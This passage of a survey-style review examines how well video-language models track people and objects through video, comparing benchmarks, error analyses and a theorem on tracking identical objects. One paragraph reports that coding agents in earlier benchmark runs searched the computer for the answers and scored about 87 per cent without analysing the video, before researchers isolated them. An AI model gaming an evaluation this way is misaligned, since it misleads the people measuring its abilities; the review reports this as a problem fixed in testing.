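Locating the person was a larger problem. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 69.5 out of 100 when a box marked the target person and 52.9 when it had to find the person itself. The score combines the share of a model's chosen actions that were right with the share of the right actions that it chose. The best system built to detect such interactions scored 47.8 when the person wasn't marked. Lei and colleagues found that these specialised systems were more reliable at assigning actions to the right person, but weaker at recognising interactions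 in general.

### Whether object interactions are the weak point

A human-object interaction consists of a person, an action and the object acted on. On *FineBench*, all 15 models did better on object manipulation than on movement or interaction between people. Nine of the eleven open models scored between 71 and 80 per cent on object manipulation over the full set. These results complicate the view, held by many researchers, that human-object interactions are a particular weakness of video-language models.

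An object can make an action easier to recognise. A phone held to someone's ear is almost enough to show what they are doing, while listening to someone and watching them may differ only by a slight turn of the head.

The object questions may also be easier to guess. InternVL-2.5-1B, the smallest of the open models, has the highest object score on the full set, even though it scores close to chance in crowds. If the right answer is very often something common, such as holding the object, a model could score well without perceiving much. Without any video, three of the models scored 43.5, 33.0 and 29.9 per cent over all questions. Faure and colleagues don't report these no-video scores separately for the object questions, so it's unclear how much guessing contributes to the object scores.

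The questions also leave out two links that the question about Anna's cup requires. They identify the person by position and refer only to "the object", so a model never has to identify the object or track what happens to it later. Accuracy fell as the models received more frames, which makes sense if most answers depend on a single moment. *FineBench* therefore provides good evidence that models can name what someone is doing to an object, but it doesn't test whether they can find that object or follow it.

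### Finding the object in someone's hands

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interacted Object Grounding in Spatio-Temporal Human-Object Interactions*, tested this on films from the same AVA dataset. In their benchmark, GIO, the system gets the person's position and the action, and has to draw a box around the object. GIO has 290,000 boxes around objects of 1,098 kinds. Annotators started from a standard list of 80 common objects, but 43 per cent of the objects people used were not on it.

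The score is average precision, where 100 is perfect. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, scored 17.5. Qwen-VL, an early vision-language model, scored 14.1. A system Liu and colleagues designed for the task reached 23.4 by also estimating the 3D positions of people and objects.

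This result contrasts sharply with *FineBench*, where models could usually name what people in these films were doing with an object, but it doesn't prove that models link people to the wrong objects. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen-VL usually found roughly the right place but drew its boxes imprecisely, which lowered its score. Some objects were hidden, such as a chair under the person sitting on it, and most of the methods processed one frame at a time. The models are also old, and none of the questions was about a whole video.

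Results from first-person video, filmed by a wearable camera, are less favourable to models on the action itself. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which a model must pick the right caption from several that differ by one noun or verb. LaViLa, a model trained on millions of clips of people handling things, scored 74.3 per cent on nouns and 46.6 per cent on verbs. This is nearly the reverse of the *FineBench* results, perhaps because the camera moves and the wearer's hands cover the object. LaViLa is also much older than the models in *FineBench*.

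### Following objects around a kitchen

Cooking is a demanding test of whether models can follow an object after someone puts it down. For *HD-EPIC* (2025), Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues asked nine people to film everything they did in their kitchens for at least three days. They collected 41 hours of video, in which annotators marked about 20,000 object movements. Participants picked up around nine objects a minute, and the average object moved 61 centimetres. Objects were often out of view or hidden behind a hand. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that this is when an assistant would most need to keep track of them.

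In one type of question, a box marks an object at a certain time and the model must count how many times that object moved during the video. In another, the model must reconstruct the object's route between counters, cupboards and drawers. The box identifies the object, so the difficulty is recognising it each time it reappears.

In early 2025, Gemini Pro scored 20.8 per cent on the object-motion questions, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It scored 27.7 per cent without the video. People scored 92.7 per cent on a sample of the questions. Perrett and colleagues found that models confused left with right and counters with drawers, so not every error came from losing track of the object.

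Later results are much better. In *EgoAdapt*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached 61.6 per cent with Qwen3-VL-8B, without retraining the model or giving it any object tracks. They tailored the instructions and the number of frames to each type of question. When the model was unsure, they repeated the question with the options in different orders, took a majority vote and added checks. Without the repeated questions and checks, the score was 46.7 per cent.

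An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore answer many of these questions from frames alone. The 15-point gain from the last step suggests that unstable multiple-choice answers had hidden some of the model's ability, though it still scored 31 points below people.

Models seem to have more trouble tracking objects over time than finding them in the first place. *PREP* (2026) reports that on another set of first-person questions, InternVideo2.5-8B scored 58.9 per cent when asked about objects visible at that moment, but only 22.2 per cent on where an object was last seen and 23.7 per cent on where someone last placed it. Two other general models showed almost the same pattern. Differences between the types of question may account for some of the gap, but it is large and consistent.

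Chaudhari, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Never Look Back* how a small error in an object's estimated position can lead to a wrong answer. Their system keeps a written record of each object's estimated positions, and a language model answers from that record alone. Half of the real movements in *HD-EPIC* were shorter than 0.8 metres, while one position estimate in twenty was wrong by more than 0.84 metres. An object that never moved could therefore appear to have moved. When the system counted every apparent shift of more than 0.3 metres, it found roughly twice as many movements as there were.

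If an identity error splits one cup into two in the record, the language model will count two cups, each with only part of the cup's history. Chaudhari and colleagues found that their record was most useful for questions about where fixed things such as cupboards are, and least useful for questions about counts and how often someone handled an object. Identical objects, like the cups in the shell game, would be harder still.

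### How much the wrong links cost

Models can link actions to the wrong person or object without losing many points on questions about whole videos. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues doubled the number of frames for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 16 to 32, its accuracy on the outfit questions rose from 37.2 to 46.0 per cent, but it became no more responsive to the name. Name swaps changed its answer in 30.6 per cent of cases with 16 frames and 28.2 per cent with 32, a difference well within the noise. Lim and colleagues found that models could answer many benchmark questions without the video or from a single frame, and on those questions mistaking one person for another may not lower a model's score.

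Faure and colleagues used a separate model to find the person in the question, then gave that person's location to the video-language models. Average accuracy on *FineBench* rose by 2.8 points for mPLUG-Owl3 and by 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains should have been larger if confusion between people caused most of the errors. But the separate model probably made mistakes too, particularly in crowds, and the averages include many scenes with only one person to identify.

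The best evidence that models answer incorrectly because they link actions to the wrong person or object comes from *Tracking the Truth*, which includes a benchmark of 977 questions about 88 videos averaging three minutes. Each question comes with simpler ones about the facts it depends on. For example, one main question is whether the player in the red shirt, number 66, passes to number 27 before a goal. The supporting questions are whether number 66 wears a red shirt, whether he passes to number 27 and whether number 27 scores.

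Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, answered 61.4 per cent of the main questions and 64.9 per cent of the supporting questions correctly. It got 69.2 per cent of the supporting questions right when it answered the main question correctly, which implies about 58 per cent when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding figures were 73 per cent and about 53 per cent. Errors on the supporting questions therefore tend to occur together with errors on the main question. But even when Gemini answered the main question correctly, it got nearly a third of the supporting questions wrong, so it must often have reached the right answer by luck or by some other route.

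Identity tracking was the weakest category. Gemini's consistency score, which measures how well it answered the supporting questions, was 59.5 per cent for identity tracking and 71.2 per cent for questions about sequences of actions. Models also make entity-association errors on VSTAT, another tracking test.

The exact scores may be unreliable. The same paper reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.4 per cent on Video-MME, which is about chance, while the much older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0 per cent. That is hard to believe, and whatever went wrong may also have lowered some models' scores on the new benchmark.

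The link between wrong facts and wrong answers is also only a correlation. A blurred or crowded video could make a model get both the facts and the answer wrong, even if correcting one player's identity would not have changed its final answer.

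## Whether the failures lie in seeing or in reasoning

A model that wrongly answers that Anna left her cup on the windowsill may have mistaken one woman for the other, or it may have seen everything correctly and lost track while working out the answer. Three benchmarks from 2026 address which mistake is more common, and their creators disagree. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, conclude that models reason well but perceive events badly. Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-MME-Logical*, describe a gap in reasoning. Cohen and Mooney (2026), in *MET-Bench*, also attribute the failures to reasoning, because models that could recognise each swap in a shell game still lost track of the ball.

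### Questions that no single frame answers

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, VSTAT, has 1,500 questions about 834 clips. They rendered 450 in the 3D program Blender, took 304 from YouTube and filmed 80 themselves. Most clips last less than 30 seconds. The questions require a model to track something throughout the clip, such as which word someone types on a keyboard, where one coloured piece of a Rubik's cube ends up, or how many shots each basketball player takes. Yu and colleagues gave models the multiple-choice questions without the video and rewrote the options wherever a model could guess the answer.

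Some answers are numbers, and a nearly correct number earns partial credit. If a die landed on its pink face six times, an answer of five earns 0.7 of a point. Partial credit raises the chance level. Someone who never watched a clip but always gave the best fixed answer for each type of task would score 37.8.

| | VSTAT score |
|---|---|
| People | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.8 |
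| Best fixed answers, without the video | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 35.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.2 |

All the open models scored below the fixed answers, including Molmo2, which trained on object tracks, and LLaVA-OneVision-2, which trained on motion data. That doesn't prove they ignored the video, because the models didn't know how often each answer is right, which is necessary for choosing the best fixed answers. The people who answered the questions could watch each clip as often as they liked, and some had helped create the benchmark, though not the questions they answered. Their score mainly shows that the questions have clear answers.

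Questions about sequences were the hardest for people, and they were also the ones on which models came closest to human scores. A long sequence strains human memory, but a language model can write it down. This fits the idea that the models struggle mainly with seeing.

### Slower videos and written records

Gemini samples one frame per second, and some events in the Blender videos last only a fifth of a second, so an event can fall between two sampled frames. To test whether this explained the low scores, Yu and colleagues took five-second videos and repeated every frame five times, so that each event lasted at least a second and appeared in at least one sampled frame. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6. The best fixed answers would score 39.2 on these questions.

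The result shows that sampling one frame of each event is not enough, but following an event can require more than one frame. Repeating frames adds no new motion. Under Liu and Lee's condition, a cup must move less than half the distance to its neighbour between sampled frames, so swapping the two cups takes at least three steps. The shortest events in the stretched videos got about one frame each. Stretching the videos by a factor of fifteen instead of five would have given those events about three frames and made a better test.

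In the second test, Yu and colleagues replaced the videos for three simple Blender tasks with written records of what was visible. The tasks were a rolling die, a shell game and a ball in a tilting box. For the die, the record gives the direction of each roll and the colours of the three visible faces at the start and after each roll. One question is how many times the pink face landed on the bottom, where it is hidden.

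Gemini 3.1 Pro solved this by deduction. The die starts with red on top and green in front. After the first roll, green is on top and pink is in front. That roll brings the bottom face to the front, so pink must have started on the bottom, opposite red. Pink is therefore on the bottom whenever red is on top. Gemini went through 19 rolls this way and correctly answered four.

The models solved these tasks perfectly when given written records, but did much worse when given video, even with five-second clips. On clips longer than ten seconds, they did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that visual perception is the main bottleneck.

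A score near chance on a long video doesn't mean that a model sees nothing, because small errors add up. Take a shell game with three cups and random swaps. Suppose a model identifies each swap correctly with probability p, otherwise picks one of the other two possible swaps at random, and never makes an updating mistake. One wrong swap always puts the ball under the wrong cup, and once the ball is misplaced, another wrong swap happens to correct it half the time. If c is the chance that the model has the right cup now, its chance after the next swap is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/2. Starting from c = 1, this gives:

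| Swaps identified correctly | Right cup after 5 swaps | Right cup after 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 35% |
| 95% | 78% | 64% |
| 99% | 95% | 91% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy. After ten swaps, a model that sees four out of five swaps correctly would score almost the same as one that guesses, so the results on longer clips are compatible with fairly good perception of single events.

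The written record also does more than replace the model's visual perception, because its writer has already divided the video into events, named each one, put them in order and left out everything else. A model might recognise a single roll of the die and still fail to notice where one roll ends and the next begins. Whether that is a failure of seeing or of reasoning depends partly on definitions, but a better visual encoder alone might not fix it. The record is also much shorter than the sequence of visual tokens it replaces.

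Yu and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that even the best models could not reliably write such records from these simple videos, although they give no scores. A model that saw every event but failed to use what it saw should have been able to write them. However, the three tasks are among the easiest in VSTAT to put into words. Yu and colleagues say that a full transcription isn't feasible for most of the others. The perfect scores therefore can't show how much reasoning a basketball game would require.

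*SVI-Bench* (2026) applied a similar oracle test to harder questions about games, replacing the video with the true play-by-play log. Accuracy rose from 4.6 to 54.0 per cent on a task that required planning over several steps, but only from 38.2 to 41.9 per cent on a forecasting task. Correct text removes most of the error when the rest of the task is bookkeeping, as with the die, but helps much less when a model must predict what a team will do next.

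### Three kinds of error

Yu and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning with the videos for a sample of 70 questions and sorted its mistakes into three kinds.

In event recognition errors, the model misidentifies what happened. In one shell game, a person swapped the centre and right cups, but Gemini's output described a swap of the left and right cups.

Entity association errors occur when the model detects an event but fails to track who or what took part. In a volleyball clip where all the players wore the same uniform, Gemini detected every touch of the ball but gave the player a new shirt number each time, even when the same player touched the ball repeatedly.

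In state update errors, the model identifies the event and the object correctly but doesn't apply the change. At the third swap in the shell game, Gemini correctly wrote that the centre and right cups changed places. It also placed the ball under the centre cup before the swap, but then left the ball there instead of moving it to the right.

More than half of the failures came from event recognition. Most of the others came from entity association, and relatively few from state updates. With only 70 questions, a share of about half could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, so it is safer to call event recognition a very common problem than the cause of most failures.

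It isn't always clear which category a mistake belongs in. In a clip of people shooting baskets, Gemini 3.0 Flash answered that four different players had taken a shot, when only three had. It had apparently counted one player in a black shirt as two people, one with white shoes and one with black shoes. Yu and colleagues class this as an event recognition error, since the model also misidentified some shots. But the wrong total seems to come from this double count, which is an association error.

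The analysis also depends on what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it processed the frames, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that lost track early may fill in the rest with invented swaps, which would look like recognition errors.

### More thinking and more tools

More reasoning didn't improve the models' scores, which suggests that poor reasoning didn't cause most of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 at a low thinking level and 43.9 at a high one, and Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 39.8 to 38.8. InternVL3.5-8B scored 30.6 without thinking and 30.2 with it. With 1,500 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only Qwen3-VL-8B clearly got worse, falling from 33.2 to 28.2.

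Longer reasoning can build on a false observation. One clip shows espresso running into two cups, then into two more, and ends with a wider view of the machine. Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly counted four cups with little thinking, but with more thinking it counted four on top of the machine, added the two below and answered six. Yu and colleagues explain that it counted the same cups twice after the view changed.

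Yu and colleagues also tested agents, which are systems that let a model plan its own steps and use tools. AVP has a model choose which parts of the video to inspect. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, which could write programs to extract and analyse frames. The coding agents took about 30 minutes per question, so they were tested on 39 questions, one from each type of video. The best fixed answers would score 50.8 on this set.

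| System | Score on 39 questions |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with AVP | 43.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6 |

One question is worth up to 2.6 points here, so the order of the four systems means little, but none did clearly better than chance. In a clip of a horse race, Claude Code had to give rider 14's position at the end. It relied on the Kentucky Derby's standard saddlecloth colours, picked out a horse in red and put rider 14 second, but the rider was twentieth. AVP usually sampled one frame per second and settled on an answer after a single look.

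These failures are weaker evidence about perception than they seem. The instructions for the coding agents recommended extracting one frame per second, which would miss the shortest events, although the agents were free to extract more. The agents also had to decide what to measure and which of several inconsistent results to trust, which takes planning as well as sight. In earlier runs, the agents searched the computer for the answers and scored about 87 per cent without analysing the frames. Yu and colleagues then isolated them from the other files and found no cheating in the reported runs.

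### A similar gap with the opposite diagnosis

Kwan and colleagues also found a large gap between people and models, but they attribute it to reasoning over time. *Video-MME-Logical* has 3,750 program-generated test videos for 25 tasks. These include following cups and cards, counting symbols, reading words that appear letter by letter, comparing speeds and working out a shape from partial views. Each task has three levels of difficulty. In the cup tasks, easy videos have four swaps in 10 seconds and hard ones have eight swaps in 20 seconds.

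People scored 95.9 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.6 and GPT-5.4 22.7. On the cup and card tasks, Gemini scored 14.0 per cent at the easy level and 3.0 at the hard one. Answers had to match the correct ones exactly, so some models may have lost marks for not answering in the required form. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.0 per cent overall, even though nine of the 25 tasks are multiple choice and guessing would get some of those right.

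For eight of the tasks, models had to list the intermediate steps, such as every swap in order. GPT-5.4 scored 17.4 per cent on these and Gemini 10.8, compared with 96.1 for people. In one shell game, GPT-5.4 named the right cup but listed the wrong swaps. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) checks counting in a similar way, by comparing the events a model reports with the true schedule. Such checks expose lucky answers, but a wrong list of swaps can come from poor perception as easily as from poor reasoning.

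The main evidence for a reasoning gap comes from training. Kwan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on up to 500,000 generated easy-level examples with written reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training examples | All tasks | Easy | Hard | Hard, cups and cards | Hard, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 25,000 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 28.4 | 6.5 | 20.4 |
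| 125,000 | 36.9 | 52.5 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 375,000 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 28.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 500,000 | 37.7 | 52.0 | 27.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Nearly all of the overall gain came from the first 25,000 examples, and the score stalled just below 40 per cent. Kwan and colleagues conclude that more data of this kind will not close the reasoning gap.

But Kwan and colleagues froze the visual encoder and the connector throughout, so only the language model could learn. If the encoder discards the information that separates one swap from another, the language model can't recover it, and the scores would level off just as they would if the model's reasoning were the limit. There is reason to suspect this loss because Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs. At the two frames per second they used, the language model receives one blended grid for each second of video.

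One column of the table does suggest that the failures lie in the language model. The model answered 20.4 per cent of the hard counting questions correctly after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples, but only 3.2 per cent after fine-tuning on 375,000. The encoder and connector had not changed, so both versions received identical visual features. Those features contained enough information to answer at least 20 per cent of the questions, but the language model became worse at using it, probably because it had adapted too closely to the short videos in its training data.

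Training on written reasoning also worked better than training on answers alone, scoring 36.8 compared with 23.9 after 25,000 examples. This doesn't clearly support the reasoning diagnosis, because the written reasoning includes which cups changed places and when. It could have taught the model to recognise swaps as well as to keep track of the ball.

Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Kwan and colleagues could train the encoder too and see whether the stall disappears. They could also give the model the program's record of every event and its time in each video, as Yu and colleagues did by hand for three tasks. If the trained model then solved the hard questions, most of the remaining error would come from extracting events from the video.

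### Models that can see and can track, but not together

Cohen and Mooney tested perception and tracking separately on the same material. In their shell game, the prompt gave the ball's starting position in text, followed by ten swaps, each shown as either a short phrase, such as "1 swap 2", or a picture. They designed the pictures to be easy to read. In one condition, the model first translated each picture into a phrase and then tracked the ball from its own phrases. The model reasoned step by step in all the tracking conditions.

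| Model | Naming the swap in a picture (%) | Tracking from text (%) | Tracking from pictures (%) | Naming the pictures, then tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 94.8 | 32.4 | 91.8 |

These models could identify the swaps and track the ball, but when they had to do both at once they did about as well as guessing. Cohen and Mooney attribute this to a failure of visual reasoning, not perception. Yet the same models reasoned almost perfectly from their own descriptions of the pictures. The failure seems to lie between perception and reasoning, in using visual information without first putting it into words.

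*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found the same pattern with pictures of written problems, including math problems. Models could accurately copy the text from the picture and solve the problem from their copy, but they did worse when they reasoned directly from the picture.

One weakness of the comparison is that the models named the pictures separately, but in the tracking test they received ten similar pictures in one prompt. They may have mixed up the pictures or their order, which would be closer to a perceptual failure. The pictures also don't require the model to find events in a moving scene. Gemini's most common mistakes on VSTAT were in finding such events, so *MET-Bench* doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' diagnosis.

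Training on one kind of input hardly helped with the other. Cohen and Mooney trained Gemma 3 4B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Training on swaps described in text raised its text score from 37.6 to 92.2 per cent, but its picture score fell from 32.8 to 27.4. Training on pictures raised the picture score to 90.4 but the text score only to 39.4. Text-only training helped LongVA with video, but mostly on questions that captions can express, whereas the shell game requires an exact update after every picture.

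With ten pictures, the stronger models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 99, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 33. The successful models may have named each swap in their reasoning before updating the ball's position, as the two-step condition made the weaker models do.

Less tidy pictures still caused trouble in another task, in which Cohen and Mooney described some actions in the video game Minecraft and asked which of four scenes would follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 88.4 per cent of the time when the scenes were written descriptions and 41.8 per cent when they were screenshots. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The descriptions included the player's position and orientation, which a model would have to infer from a screenshot, so the gap combines difficulty in seeing the picture with difficulty in working out what it implies.

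### Why both diagnoses can be right

In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues blamed the language model for errors on simple questions about time. Two years later, Yu and colleagues found almost the opposite. The results are compatible, partly because the language models differ so much. The small models of 2024 often failed even when captions stated the answer, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro makes no mistakes when given the written record of the die. Once a language model can keep track of events described in text, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from perception.

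Some events also take more detail to tell apart than others. Li, Liu and colleagues' probe only had to detect coarse differences, such as whether a cat or a person came first. Features can encode that order without encoding which of two identical cups moved left during a fifth of a second.

The probe tested only whether the information was present, whereas replacing a video with text tests how well the model finds events, recognises them and passes them on in a usable form, all together. A model could therefore pass a probe test, reason perfectly from text and still fail on the video. Kim and colleagues' model had a similar problem with speed before its extra training.

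Information can also be lost in the connector, as Han and colleagues found with reversed videos. The loss also depends on the number of tokens. Keeping every time step instead of merging some gave a 13-point advantage with 256 tokens, but only a 3-point advantage with 1,024. Replacing the encoder would not fix such a failure, even though it looks like poor perception from outside the model.

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) proposes a different explanation. Most memory systems for video store what a model has seen, but the ball's location depends on every swap so far. The paper's method feeds each layer's earlier output back into the layer as the video continues, so the model can carry a location forward and update it. If models fail because they lack this ability, perceiving each swap more clearly would only partly solve the problem.

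Whether the failures lie in seeing or in reasoning probably varies between tasks that researchers group together as state tracking. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on real videos without labelled answers and tested it on 185 VSTAT questions that required a running total. Its score rose by between 4 and 12 points, allowing for uncertainty. On the shell game, the same kind of training raised accuracy only from 31 to 33 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Unlike a running total, a shell game with identical cups requires the model to know which object is which.

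### Results from later in 2026

The results published with VSTAT and *Video-MME-Logical* cover models only up to early 2026. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro still led the VSTAT leaderboard with a score of 44.5. The diagnosis of poor perception therefore applies to that model and earlier ones, and may not hold for the strongest models at the end of the year.

The closest newer result comes from the card version of Liu and Lee's shell game, in which a viewer has to follow one face-down card among several. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 answered correctly on all 56 newly generated videos, which it can't have memorised during training because they had not been released. GPT-6.1 apparently received up to eight frames per second, compared with one for Gemini on VSTAT, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from better perception and how much from more frames. The card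 videos are also much tidier than VSTAT's volleyball clips, in which several players in the same uniform move at once.

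## Whether identical objects can be tracked without writing out their paths

Liu and Lee designed their shell-game benchmark, VET-Bench, so that a model that loses track of an object can't find it again by its appearance. They also proved a theorem suggesting that models of the usual design need intermediate steps to follow identical objects through long videos, and trained a model to write out such steps.

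### Three objects and five swaps

VET-Bench has 100 computer-generated videos of about 12 seconds each. Half are shell games, in which one of three identical cups lifts to show a ball and the cups then swap places five times. In the other half, three playing cards turn face down and swap places five times, and the model has to find the queen of hearts. VSTAT, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, covers a much wider range of tracking tasks, but VET-Bench leaves fewer ways to find the answer without following the swaps.

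In March 2026, Liu and Lee reported scores between 25 and 37 per cent for 16 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Guessing on 100 questions would average 33 per cent and usually score between 24 and 43 per cent, so no model did detectably better than chance.

Most of the models were almost always right when the cups stayed still. A single swap lowered their accuracy sharply, and further swaps soon reduced it to chance. The models were also close to chance with only two cups, where the answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Since one swap requires only one update, errors become common well before a model has a long sequence to track.

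Gemini 3 Pro updated the ball's position logically after each swap it described, so its errors seem to come from misperceived or invented swaps. It described swaps even in videos that had none, although it could usually name the right cup when asked where the ball was at the start.

Sparse sampling may have contributed. At one frame per second, each cup in a two-second swap moves about half the gap between neighbouring cups per frame if the cups are neighbours, and the whole gap if they are the two outer cups. Under Liu and Lee's condition, that is too far to match the cups across frames. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because *Ask About the Right Moment* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 28 per cent on both games at eight frames per second.

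The videos may be easier than Liu and Lee intended. They designed the videos so that no single frame would reveal a swap, but in the paths they published, a cup swings out of line on its way to its new place. A frame from the middle of a swap therefore probably shows which two cups are moving. A model that knows the game consists only of swaps could identify each swap from one such frame, without following any cup. This makes a high score weaker evidence of continuous tracking than it seems.

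### Cup games filmed with real people

The Perception Test includes 189 clips of people playing similar games. Liu and Lee found that a model could answer many of them without tracking anything. Some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, and two of the clips ended with someone lifting the cups to show the answer. Removing clips with such cues left 107, of which 65 had three cups and at least one swap.

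Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on what the paper calls the full dataset, 36 per cent on the 107 clips and 31 per cent on the 65. The paper presents the drop as evidence that visual cues and easy cases had hidden a failure to track.

The size of the fall is misleading, though. Gemini answered 39 of the 107 questions correctly. Even if it had been right on all 82 excluded clips, it would have scored only 64 per cent on the original 189, assuming one question per clip. The 80 per cent probably comes from the whole Perception Test, which has 3,525 test videos and mostly covers other things.

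The score of 31 per cent is still poor, but tracking errors may not entirely explain it. Answers must give the ball's position from the point of view of the person moving the cups. According to *Ask About the Right Moment*, that person faces the camera in 73 of the 107 clips, so a model could follow the correct cup and then confuse left with right.

### Combining swaps

The theoretical argument starts from the way swaps combine. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, and each swap is a simple permutation that exchanges two of them. Suppose the ball is under cup A, and the swaps are the same as in the shell game at the beginning:

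| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C |
| After swapping left and middle | B | A | C |
| After swapping middle and right | B | C | A |
| After swapping left and middle | C | B | A |

Composing permutations means working out their combined effect. Here, the three swaps together exchange the outer cups and return the middle one to its place, so the ball ends up on the right. The order of the swaps matters, so a model can't find the answer by counting how often each kind occurred. If the two left-middle swaps came first, they would cancel out, and the final middle-right swap would leave the ball on the left.

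The grouping doesn't matter, however. One worker could combine the first two swaps while another combined the next two, and a third could then combine their results. Combining swaps in pairs takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten rounds for 1,000. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, and Liu and Lee derive their measure of the problem's difficulty from this growth.

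### The theorem

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND and OR, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between the input and the answer. Gates at the same level work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Three classes matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length:

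- AC0 circuits have the same depth however long the input is.
- TC0 circuits also have a fixed depth, but they can use gates that count, for example to check whether most of their inputs are on.
- NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. The hardest problems in NC1 are called NC1-complete, which means that AC0 circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into each of them.

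Liu and Lee proved that tracking k identical objects is NC1-complete for any fixed k of five or more. Tracking here means deciding whether every object ends the video where it started. They assume that the frames have a fixed size, that an NC1 circuit can find the centre of each object, that no object moves further than some distance d between frames, and that objects are always more than 2d apart.

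The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NC1. Each object has exactly one possible match in the next frame. If two objects in that frame were both within d of its old position, they would be at most 2d apart, which the assumptions rule out. For the same reason, two objects can't share a match. Each pair of neighbouring frames therefore gives one permutation, and a circuit can compose these permutations in pairs, repeating until one remains. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of frames, which NC1 allows.

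The second half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NC1. A 1989 result by David Barrington implies that deciding whether a sequence of swaps restores five items to their original order is NC1-complete. Liu and Lee translate any such sequence into a video by placing five objects in a row and replacing each swap with a short clip in which one object passes above its neighbour while the neighbour passes below. Any further objects stay still at a safe distance. When the clips play in order, every object returns to its starting place only if the sequence restores the original order. A system that solves the tracking problem can therefore solve Barrington's problem, and with it every problem in NC1.

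A transformer has the same number of layers however long the video is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that TC0 circuits can simulate such a network. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such network can correctly track five or more identical objects through videos of every length in a single pass.

Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit. The model processes each new piece of text together with everything it has already written, so a model that records the ball's position after every swap gets more sequential steps as the video gets longer.

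### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to VET-Bench's games, which have only three objects. Liu and Lee acknowledge that having fewer objects may allow shortcuts, and one is easy to find for three cups.

Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. Give each swap a code, which is the sum of its two places, with 3 counting as 0. Swapping left and middle has code 1, middle and right has code 0, and left and right has code 2. A swap with code a moves a ball from place x to place a − x, adding 3 if the result is negative. This works even when the swap doesn't involve the ball. If the ball is at place 2 and the swap has code 1, the result is −1, which becomes 2, so the ball stays where it is. After three swaps, its place is

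a₃ − a₂ + a₁ − x

In the example above, this is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, the place on the right. The same alternating sum works for any number of swaps, as long as we add or subtract 3 until the result is 0, 1 or 2. A circuit with counting gates can add all the terms at once, so its depth doesn't have to grow with the length of the game. The theorem therefore does not imply that a transformer needs written steps to track three cups, however long the video is. A more complicated version of this method works for four objects, but no such shortcut exists for five or more if TC0 and NC1 differ.

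The theorem also does not apply to any particular short video. Composing five swaps in pairs takes three rounds, and models have dozens of layers. If the objects look different, a model can match them by appearance between the first and last frames, which an AC0 circuit can do. This covers many everyday videos. Where intermediate steps are necessary, they don't have to be written coordinates, because any mechanism that lets the number of sequential steps grow with the video's length would avoid the limit.

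A network that can solve a problem in principle may still fail to learn how. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup videos, giving it only the final answers. After 60 passes through the data, its answers were still no better than chance. They compare this failure with the known difficulty of training networks to tell whether a count is odd or even.

The alternating sum depends on all five codes, so if the three possible swaps are equally likely, a model that had learned to recognise only four swaps out of five would still score no better than chance. Training on answers therefore gives it almost no reward for partial progress. A result from one small model and 500 videos can't show that this kind of training always fails, but it is what we would expect from the structure of the game.

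### Writing out the path

When asked where the queen of hearts ended up, Molmo2 answered only "left" or "right" and was wrong most of the time. It could already write out an object's path, with one position every half second, and Liu and Lee's remedy, spatiotemporal grounded chain-of-thought (SGCoT), uses this ability.

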